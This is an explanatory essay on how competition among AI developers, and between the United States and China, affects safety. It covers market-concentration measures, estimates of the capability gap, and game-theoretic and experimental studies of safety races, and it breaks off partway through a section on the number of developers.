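# How Competition Between AI Developers, and Between the United States and China, Affects Safety

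## Who competes at the frontier and how close they are

A handful of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They compete for customers, investors, researchers and chips, and the American and Chinese governments regard the outcome as a matter of national power. This competition affects safety because a company that delays a model for another month of testing gives its rivals an extra month to catch up or pull ahead. Some people expect a close race to push every company towards less care. Others argue that rivals also catch each other's failures, and that customers can stop using a product that does damage. In either case, the effect on safety depends a good deal on how many companies are competing and how far apart they are.

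A *frontier developer* is a company or institute whose best models are at or close to the highest capability reached anywhere. Its *safety effort* is the compute (processing power), staff and time it uses to make its models less dangerous, including tests before release. A *lead* is the number of months between one developer or country reaching a capability and another reaching the same one. If one company passes some level in January and another passes it in June, the first had a five-month lead.

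### The companies

Five American companies matter most in late 2026: Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and SpaceXAI, also known as xAI (Grok). The leading Chinese developers are Moonshot AI (Kimi), DeepSeek, Z.ai (GLM), formerly Zhipu, and Alibaba (Qwen). ByteDance and Tencent also run large chatbot businesses in China. The number of leading Chinese developers has grown. In November 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, examined a Moonshot model and remarked on how many Chinese companies were now reaching China's domestic frontier.

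A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. The American companies keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet, while the Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish theirs. Anyone can download, run and alter a model with *open weights*, and the developer cannot recall the copies. But another Chinese company, Alibaba, has kept some of its strongest Qwen models closed, and OpenAI and Google have each published the weights of smaller models.

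Whether the Chinese companies count as frontier developers depends on the month and on how close to the leaders a developer must be to count. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding. That month it ranked third in the world on the list kept by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the same firm's index, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

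### Counting competitors

*Concentration* is the degree to which a few developers hold a market. The simplest measure is their number, but a number treats a giant and a start-up alike. Competition authorities therefore use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the market shares:

$$HHI = 10{,}000 \times \sum_i s_i^2$$

where $s_i$ is the share of company $i$ as a fraction of the market. With shares in percent the factor of 10,000 drops out. Suppose four developers hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. The index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the two smallest merge, it rises to 1,600 + 900 + 900 = 3,400. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated, here 3.3 before the merger and 2.9 after it. A monopoly scores 10,000. American agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

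Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied this index to the whole AI supply chain, from models down to refined minerals. Some of the values follow, each with the calculated number of equal-sized participants that would produce it.

| What is counted | HHI | Equal participants |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | about 490 | 20 |
| Model use through OpenRouter, July 2026, by company | about 1,150 | 9 |
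| Cloud infrastructure, by company | 1,410 | 7 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips, by company | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Frontier models released in 2026 (to July), by country | about 5,539 | 1.8 |
| Advanced chip packaging, by company | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print leading-edge chips, by company | about 10,000 | 1 |

The industry has twenty competitors, nine, or fewer than two, depending on the counting method. Each count is valid, but each has a weakness that matters here.

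No company dominates usage on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to many companies' models over one connection. On July 20, 2026, the largest company there had 19 percent of the traffic and no other reached 16 percent. But this traffic excludes people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. OpenRouter's customers also tend to shop around, which probably helps explain why Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap, drew about 66 percent of its activity that month. A test run that cost the UK's AI Security Institute about $85 with an Anthropic model would have cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro at advertised prices.

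The count of released models has a different problem: it gives every release the same weight. Akimitsu's sample for 2025 has 164 "frontier" models, 79 from Chinese organisations and 68 from American ones, but only a few of them can have been close to the best in the world. Which country is ahead also depends on the rule for including models. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as summarised by Caixin Global (2026), lists 50 American models and 30 Chinese. Akimitsu's index by country rises from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, but the 2026 value rests on 23 models from a partial year, and he marks it as provisional. The 2025 shares, 48 and 41 percent, give an index of only about 4,000.

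Measuring developers by revenue would greatly understate the Chinese side, because capability is what matters for safety. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, while Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking valuations in the trillions of dollars by October 2026. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released in June 2026. DeepSeek offers its chatbot for free. An index weighted by revenue would give such companies almost no weight, however capable their models were.

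Concentration is highest in chips. One firm supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, the specialised processors that train and run models, and that share alone would put the index above 7,300. These figures measure concentration among sellers, but judging who could train the next large model requires knowing how the chips are divided among buyers.

The index also doesn't measure how far apart developers are in a race, and better data would not change that. Two developers with equal shares score 5,000 whether they are a week or two years apart, so the gap has to be measured another way. Competition authorities use the index to judge market power, roughly the ability to charge too much, and even for that purpose Akimitsu repeats other economists' warnings against inferring it directly from concentration.

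### Measuring the distance

Three organisations publish most of the careful estimates, and they go about it in different ways.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its May 2026 estimate measures how far open-weight models lag behind the best model in the world. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The lag is the number of days since that date. Epoch AI also compared the two countries directly, including closed models from both, and found that every model at the top of the index since 2023 came from the United States. A later analysis, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, uses a version of the index that covers only cyber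 tasks.

CAISI (2026) adapted its method from the theory of school examinations, treating each model as a student with an ability $\theta$ and each task as a question with a difficulty $\delta$. The chance of success is $\sigma(\theta-\delta)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that equals one half when ability and difficulty match. CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models from 16 benchmarks, drew one trend line through the American frontier models and another through the Chinese ones, and measured the gap between the lines in time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used the same scale two months later.

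*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, covers only hacking. AISI gave 70 narrow tasks to GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with five attempts at each task, and then had them attack simulated networks. One of these attacks, which has 32 steps and targets a corporate network of about 20 computers, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI then looked for the older closed model that had done about as well.

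| Evaluator and date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese model behind best American model | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight model behind best closed model | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subject areas | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all subjects | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber only | about 4 months |
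| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates made during 2026 put the gap at four to eight months. In the cyber rows, AISI's July figure was a narrowing from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models from most of 2025. Epoch's October figure is only weak evidence that the gap has widened again, because the two organisations use different tasks and different rules for deciding when one model has matched another.

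Press estimates vary more widely. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported that a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the gap in early October at 3 percent, a record low. Less than eight weeks later, Tom's Hardware projected that the gap might grow to nine months if restrictions on chips and on copying from American models remained effective.

### Why the figures disagree

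Part of the spread in estimates comes from how the gap is calculated. Companies release models in jumps, so a follower's model rarely matches an older leading model exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 lists three options: match the follower's model to the next frontier model above it, match it to the next one below, or fit smooth lines through both series and measure the gap between the lines. The first two err in opposite directions, and scaling01 prefers the third.

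Epoch AI's data for one winter and spring support estimates of open models' lag of four, six or about seven months, depending on the method. Epoch's four-month figure uses a generous test, which counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older frontier model in at least 5 percent of statistical re-runs. If the open model's best estimate has to be strictly higher, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points on the index, which is about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch finds the frontier has gained since September 2024.

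The choice of tests matters at least as much. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected for its own technical report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind the American frontier. CAISI, which committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that developers could not have trained on, found a gap of eight months. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100, but a test can't separate good models when they all score near the maximum. On a private software test, in which the model has to rewrite a program in another language, the scores were 44 and 78. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, so its own estimate of a four-month gap may be too low.

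The same caution applies to gaps in percent. The record-low 3 percent gap in Bloomberg Intelligence's report is the difference between 81.1 and 83.4 on LiveBench, a single test suite. In the same report, only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese. On the Artificial Analysis index in November, the best Chinese model was 28 percent below the leader, partly because new American models had appeared and partly because Artificial Analysis had changed its tests. One can't convert a percentage gap into a time lag without knowing how fast the score has been changing.

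How close a model is to the frontier also depends on the task. A model can match the best at building web pages but be well behind at breaking into browsers. Kimi K3, the model behind the July headlines, did much worse when the British and American institutes tested it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking, and The Decoder reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 in it but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

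### What a benchmark lag leaves out

All these measurements record how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. *Catch-up time*, the months a follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped, can be much longer after the leader's capabilities jump. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on cyber in that it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. But on a test of writing working attacks on a browser engine, CAISI scored it at 21, against 41 for GPT-5.5 and 57 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the leap those two closed models made in April.

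The measurements also leave out the time models spend inside companies before release. Evaluators mostly date a model from its release, when its developer may already have had it for months. Suppose an American company tests a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese company releases its own after one. The gap between the release dates is then two months shorter than the real lead. Some systems are never released. Epoch's table lists a Google DeepMind mathematics system as "Unreleased", with no score. Leading closed developers hold models back for safety, business or secrecy, and outsiders can only guess how much this distorts the measured gap. In all likelihood, the American lead is longer than it looks.

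Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its estimate for Grok 4, released in July 2025, is 5.0 × 10²⁶, though it labels that one speculative. The two models have nearly the same score on the capabilities index, but Grok 4 may have used about 86 times as much training compute. This difference could reflect Chinese efficiency, help from copying, or how much more the American companies could still do with their hardware, but it cannot be converted into a lag in months. Chips and the speed at which methods spread largely explain why the lag persists and what could widen or close it.

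### Companies and states

Discussions of "the AI race" tend to conflate two questions that have different answers: how many companies compete, and whether the United States and China compete as states.

An American developer's closest rivals are other American developers. In Epoch's May 2026 table, the best recent models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between about 155 and 159 on the capabilities index, with overlapping margins of error. At a rate of progress of 14 points a year, the fourth company was less than four months behind the first. The best Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, scored just under 152. OpenAI would still have had three companies close behind it if every Chinese developer had shut down that month. A merger between two of the four American companies would not have changed the gap with China.

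The contest between states has less to do with these numbers than one might expect. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, writes that when she went to Washington and asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Her *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that people count other things as part of the gap, such as China's resources and ambitions, many of which do little for frontier capability, and that they fear losing more than the benchmarks justify. By her account, a government could be eight months ahead and still act as if it had no lead.

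A single US federal law can bind all five American companies, however close the race between them, but no authority can impose such a law on both the United States and China.

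## How a race lowers safety and how a lead can protect it

A company that tests a model for an extra month bears the delay alone, while the lower chance of catastrophe benefits everyone, including its rivals. Catastrophe is a *shared hazard*, a risk that falls on everyone whichever developer causes it. This gives each company a reason to take less care than it would like all of them to take. *Racing*, or developing as fast as possible because a rival might finish first, adds to the problem. A lead seems to ease this problem, since a company that is six months ahead could spend some of those months on safety and still finish first. Economists and political scientists have studied both ideas with small mathematical models, in which whether the lead helps depends a good deal on what the follower does in the meantime.

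### A race with one winner

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report from Oxford that models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability $c$ is a random number between 0 and $\mu$, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$, so only the winner's safety level affects the outcome.

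A team that wins and avoids disaster gets a payoff of 1, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team that loses to a successful rival gets $1-e$, where $e$ is the *enmity* between teams, or how much a team minds a rival's win. At $e = 0.4$, for example, a team regards a rival's win as 40 percent as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*). At $e = 0$ no team minds who wins, and at $e = 1$ a team regards a rival's win as being as bad as a disaster.

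Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can overtake it only by going below $s - \Delta$. Winning that way is worth slightly less than $s - \Delta$ to the runner-up, while losing is worth $(1-e)s$. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as

$$s - \Delta \le (1-e)\,s, \quad \text{which means} \quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

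The leader sets its safety as high as it can without tempting the runner-up, which means $\Delta/e$, or 1 if $\Delta/e$ is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result, as do Bova and colleagues when they restate the model. This is a Nash equilibrium because no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

One unit of capability in this formula is the progress a team gives up by going from no precautions to complete ones. If complete precautions would set a team back by a year, a three-month lead is a $\Delta$ of 0.25. With enmity at 1, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.25, which leaves a 75 percent chance of disaster. With enmity at 0.5 it would choose 0.5, and at 0.25 it would choose complete safety. Nobody has measured how far complete precautions would set a team back, so these numbers only illustrate the formula.

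The lead over the nearest rival is the one that matters here, and the leading American company's nearest rival is another American company. Amodei's argument about the lead over China therefore relies on the assumption that the American companies have already stopped racing each other.

The model also gives an average risk. Take capabilities between 0 and 1 and an enmity of 1, so that the leader's safety simply equals its lead. On average, $n$ random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into $n+1$ stretches of equal length. The expected gap between the top two teams is therefore $1/(n+1)$, and

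$$P(\text{disaster}) = 1 - \frac{1}{n+1} = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

That is 2/3 for two teams and 5/6 for five. The paper's general formula for $\mu \le e$, $1 - \mu/(e(n+1))$, gives the same values. Adding teams raises the risk here because it shrinks the leader's expected lead, though models that vary the number of firms in other ways give less simple results.

Halving enmity to 0.5 lowers the risk to 42 percent for two teams and 67 percent for five. Doubling $\mu$ has the same effect, because the formula depends only on the ratio of $\mu$ to $e$. When $\mu$ is high, ability decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on precautions. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little about $\mu$, since the technology largely determines it. They put more hope in lowering enmity, for instance by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects.

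Sharing the prize would have a similar effect. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, a promise by every developer to donate part of any enormous profit it makes from AI. If the winner gives away half, and the teams regard the donation as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 1 has the same effect as an enmity of 0.625. A lead of 0.25 then supports a safety level of 0.4. In their design, the promise binds only if every competitor signs. The winner might also be powerful enough to break it.

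These percentages are not forecasts, and they depend heavily on the assumption that finishing far ahead is worth no more than finishing just ahead. Under that assumption, the leader is willing to use its whole lead for precautions. A real company may prefer to keep the lead and make money from it.

### When the follower gambles

The leader always wins in that model, so a reckless runner-up can push the leader into taking risks but never causes the disaster itself. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models races between states, and in its model the runner-up can cause the disaster.

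In this model, two states compete for a decisive military or political advantage. Each has one of three levels of knowledge about a technology and may learn more over time. In every period, a state either waits or deploys some version of the technology. The most advanced version it knows how to build is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster, unless the state has reached the third level, where it can deploy safely. President Eisenhower faced a similar choice when he authorized American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion, although he knew that this made an unintended nuclear war more likely.

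Each state loses 1 if there is a disaster and $e$ if its rival wins. Since $e$ is below 1, both would rather lose the race than see a disaster. The laggard can wait and hope to learn more, or it can deploy technology it barely understands. It waits if enmity ($e$) is only moderate, or if its inferior technology would probably fail anyway, and in those cases a gap between the states is safer than a tie. But if enmity is high and the inferior technology has a fair chance of working, the laggard deploys it despite the risk. The leader may then deploy early too, to end the contest before the laggard causes a disaster. Under these conditions the danger falls when the laggard catches up, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better.

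This complicates the case for a long lead. A lead lowers the risk if the follower gives up or doesn't much mind losing. But a desperate follower that is still capable is more dangerous when it is behind than when it is level with the leader. Chinese developers four to eight months behind are still capable, though it is unclear whether a system that far from the frontier could give them a decisive advantage. Stafford and colleagues are wary of telling governments to widen or narrow a gap, and suggest that reducing enmity may do more good.

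They also find that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one example with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Just above 17 percent, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard holds back, and above about 20 percent there is one in which the leader also waits. Lowering the risk per attempt from just above 17 percent to just below it would therefore make the race more likely to end in disaster. Once the technology is so safe that both states deploy it regardless, further improvements only reduce the chance of disaster.

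The paper is a preliminary draft. It reports the least dangerous equilibrium in each case, so states that failed to coordinate on that equilibrium would face more danger.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, because a team that doesn't know where it stands only slightly improves its chance of winning by dropping a precaution. If a runner-up knows the exact gap, it can work out how much caution it must give up to be sure of winning.

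Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity and range of capabilities | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e = 1$, $\mu = 1$ | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| $e = 1$, $\mu = 2$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| $e = 0.5$, $\mu = 1$ | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, safety is highest under general ignorance, when teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's. Whether it is safer for teams to know each other's capabilities or only their own varies by row. The 2013 paper described general ignorance as close to the real situation, because researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Public benchmarks and monthly rankings have since made that assumption much less realistic.

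In *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) studied the same question for states building a dangerous military technology. In their model, disclosure makes states compete less if it reveals a wide gap, but makes them cut safety drastically to win if it reveals a narrow one. They find public information less risky than private information in most circumstances. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small advantage in performance raises the chance of victory by more. The race in Armstrong and colleagues' model is as decisive as a race can be, because the higher score always wins. This probably accounts for some of the danger in their results.

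*Information Hazards in AI Races*, a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that a developer may put too much into capability and too little into safety if it overestimates its rival. Published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models differ enough to make that mistake easy.

### Choosing a speed at every moment

The teams in the 2013 model choose once, and the race ends. Real companies can speed up or slow down in response to each other. That makes *pacing* possible, where companies deliberately develop AI more slowly than they could so that safety work can keep up. Amodei called for this in September 2026. Less than two weeks later, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when two firms that care only about profit would pace themselves without a government forcing them.

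Each firm in their model chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and of institutions, advances at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time, at a rate that may rise with the firm's distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate $\alpha$ and shrinks with its rival's capability at a lower rate $\beta$.

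Start with the simplest case, in which the two firms are level, both stand exactly at the threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant $\lambda$ however far they go. If both pace, they advance at speed $g$, their profits grow at $g(\alpha-\beta)$ and they run no risk. If both race, their profits grow at $\alpha-\beta$ but they live with the hazard. With a discount rate $r$, the two paths are worth these multiples of current yearly profit:

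$$\text{pacing: } \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha-\beta)} \qquad\qquad \text{racing: } \frac{1}{r - (\alpha-\beta) + \lambda}$$

Pacing is worth more when $\lambda$ exceeds $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, the growth that the firms give up by slowing down.

If $\alpha = 0.3$, $\beta = 0.2$ and $r = 0.2$ a year, and safety advances at half of full speed, the cutoff is $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$. At a hazard of 0.08 a year, or roughly an 8 percent chance of disaster in the first year, pacing is worth 6.7 years of current profit and racing is worth 5.6. At a hazard of 0.04, racing is worth 7.1 and both firms race, although this gives them a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years. The calculation counts only the firms' own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if the firms also counted everyone else's losses.

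Even when both firms prefer joint pacing, it may not happen. If the leader faces a rival that will never slow down, slowing down alone means giving up its own growth while the rival's progress keeps reducing its profits. This sacrifice is $(1-g)\alpha$, or 0.15 in the example, and slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is higher than that. The two cutoffs, one for joint pacing and one for slowing down alone, separate three regions.

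| Hazard | Condition | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | $\lambda < (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Firms race, and permanent joint pacing is impossible |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | between the cutoffs | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 0.15 | $\lambda > (1-g)\alpha$ | Pacing, but not universal racing |

If the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace $\lambda$ with an effective hazard, which is the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. The same cutoffs then apply. In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Two firms can keep racing there even though each would be better off if both slowed down.

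In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up with the leader. The leader chooses a distance above the safety threshold, which may be zero, races to that point, and stops until either the threshold or the follower reaches its level. If the threshold reaches it first, the leader advances with the threshold while the follower closes the gap. If the follower reaches it first, both firms wait for the threshold. Once the threshold and both firms are level, the firms advance with it together. But if safety is too far behind when the game begins, waiting isn't worthwhile and the leader never stops.

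So the leader in this model does use its lead for safety, but it gives up first place by doing so, and it slows down only because the rival will then pace as well. Slowing down is less worthwhile against a rival that will always race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader with a small advantage could slow to the threshold until its rival draws level, after which both would race. This would be worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing straight away. The leader therefore gives up a safe interval to avoid a 1.5 percent lower payoff, so a company that gave even a little weight to other people's losses might well choose differently. The length of such an interval depends on how fast the follower closes the gap, and real leads differ a lot in how long they last.

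Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier. If $g$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs in the example fall to 0.01 and 0.03. Making it less dangerous to be above the threshold can make pacing harder. If the hazard falls from 0.06 to 0.04, the firms leave the region where they could have paced without risk, and they race instead. Stafford and colleagues found something similar for states.

Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, assumes that safety progresses at a fixed speed that neither firm can change. If safety research requires studying the most capable AI models, then slowing their development also slows safety progress, and the case for pacing gets weaker. The model also has only two firms. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but they wrote the model for companies.

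### Hidden progress

The analysis so far assumes that each firm can always see the other's capability. In practice, companies keep new models to themselves for a while, often for months. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag during which a new internal model earns nothing, poses no danger and is hidden from the rival. Both firms pace until one sees the other race, and then both race forever.

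The lag makes cheating more attractive. A firm that secretly races for the length of the lag, $L$, gains a lead of $L(1-g)$ before its rival can respond. Since both firms then race at the same speed, it keeps that lead and the higher profits it brings until disaster strikes. In the numerical example, with a constant hazard of 0.06 a year, the paper's formula implies that the firms can sustain pacing only if models stay hidden for less than about eight months. At a hazard of 0.08, the limit is a little over two years. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, the firms can sustain pacing whatever the lag, and if it is below the lower cutoff, they can't sustain it at all.

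Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress early. An outside evaluator working inside the companies might make this possible, and they name METR, which measures what AI systems can do, as a candidate.

Competitors can use information differently in the two models, which explains why Fudenberg and Koh's result seems to contradict the finding that teams are safest when they know nothing. In the 2013 model, each team chooses its precautions once, so the runner-up can use news of a close race only to decide how far to cut them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to a rival's acceleration by accelerating too, and the sooner they see it, the less the rival gains from accelerating. Their repeated game seems closer to the situation of companies that release several models a year and can change their plans between releases.

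### How people behave when they fall behind

All these results concern players who calculate perfectly, and there is little evidence about how people behave in such a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

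The researchers put the participants in pairs and told them they were companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 point each that round, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round, which makes nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize.

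Players who won or tied could still lose everything to a setback. The probability of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. For a player who chose Unsafe in every round, it was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

These payoffs give players a strong incentive to choose Unsafe at least once. In a nine-round game against someone who always plays safe, a player who makes a single unsafe choice wins the whole prize unless there is a setback. Even in the 90 percent group, the risk of a setback from that one choice is only 10 percent, so its expected value is about 99 points, compared with 59 for each of two players who stay safe and tie. Unsurprisingly, participants in every group often chose Unsafe.

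Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that people's attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The difference between the two groups was only 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers added the 10 percent group later. Its members seem to have chosen Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation, though one caption in the paper gives the opposite direction.

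The finding in the title comes from analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance. The clearest pattern in those analyses is that people copied their opponents. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the regression, if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. In the analysis the researchers had registered, which accounts for differences between pairs, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result fell just short of statistical significance.

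The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant when the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimate has the opposite sign, meaning that those who were ahead were more inclined to choose Unsafe again. Together, the variables explain very little of the variation in choices. The paper's title considerably overstates this evidence.

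The experiment also differs from the situation AI companies face. The setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, and two unsafe players earned more in every round than two safe ones. The participants were strangers playing a short game for small stakes. A frontier developer has several rivals, and its employees, customers and regulators may object to what it does. Its managers can also talk to those at other companies.

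Of these patterns, copying seems the most likely to hold outside the experiment, because people also tend to copy each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best together by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Players in the race experiment copied caution as well as carelessness, and were more likely to switch to Safe after an opponent had chosen it.

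## How the number of developers changes the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every added team raises the risk of disaster, which would suggest a policy of having fewer developers. Economists who have since modelled the number of competitors directly mostly agree that a single developer would take more care than two, but they disagree about what happens beyond two. Much of the disagreement comes from whether they assume that a newcomer brings its own resources or takes a share of everyone else's, and whether they assume that it adds a danger of its own.

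### Splitting a fixed pool

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. Shifting resources to safety makes a firm's AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe, but it also delays the AGI and makes the firm less likely to finish first. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

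A firm with no rivals hurries only to get its profits sooner. If it has rivals, hurrying also helps it win the prize before they do. The industry as a whole gains nothing when one firm beats another, since one of them will win in any case.

A small example with the same ingredients, though not the paper's own equations, shows the effect in numbers. Suppose $N$ firms share a pool equally, and firm $i$ spends a fraction $x_i$ of its part on speed and the rest on safety. If the whole pool went to speed, AGI would arrive after one year on average, and if half did, after two. A firm's chance of being first is its share of all spending on speed. If it wins, its AGI causes a catastrophe with probability $x_i$. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, a catastrophe costs every firm 1, and firms discount the future at 10 percent a year. Firm $i$ then expects

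$$U_i = \frac{x_i(1-x_i) - \sum_j x_j^2}{0.1N + \sum_j x_j}$$

The first term in the numerator stands for a safe win by firm $i$, and the sum stands for a catastrophe caused by any firm, including $i$. The denominator accounts for how soon AGI arrives. If every firm chooses its best $x_i$ given what the others do, the results are as follows.

| Firms | Chance of catastrophe | What each firm expects from AGI when it arrives | Chance of catastrophe if every firm has twice the resources |
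|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | +0.71 | 11.6% |
| 2 | 22.1% | +0.17 | 21.4% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 0 | 25.0% |
| 4 | 26.5% | −0.08 | 26.8% |
| 5 | 27.3% | −0.13 | 27.8% |

The largest step is from one firm to two. Going from four to five adds less than a percentage point.

Some resources are closer to a fixed pool than others. Factories can make only a limited number of advanced chips over a year or so, and one developer's order may well leave fewer for its rivals. Money is less fixed, because a new developer often brings its own investors.

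### Racing for something nobody wants

The third column of the table turns negative above three firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call this point the critical market size. Below it, each firm can expect to gain from the arrival of AGI. Adding firms makes the catastrophe more likely and reduces each firm's chance of winning the prize, so above the critical size each firm expects to lose, but they all keep racing.

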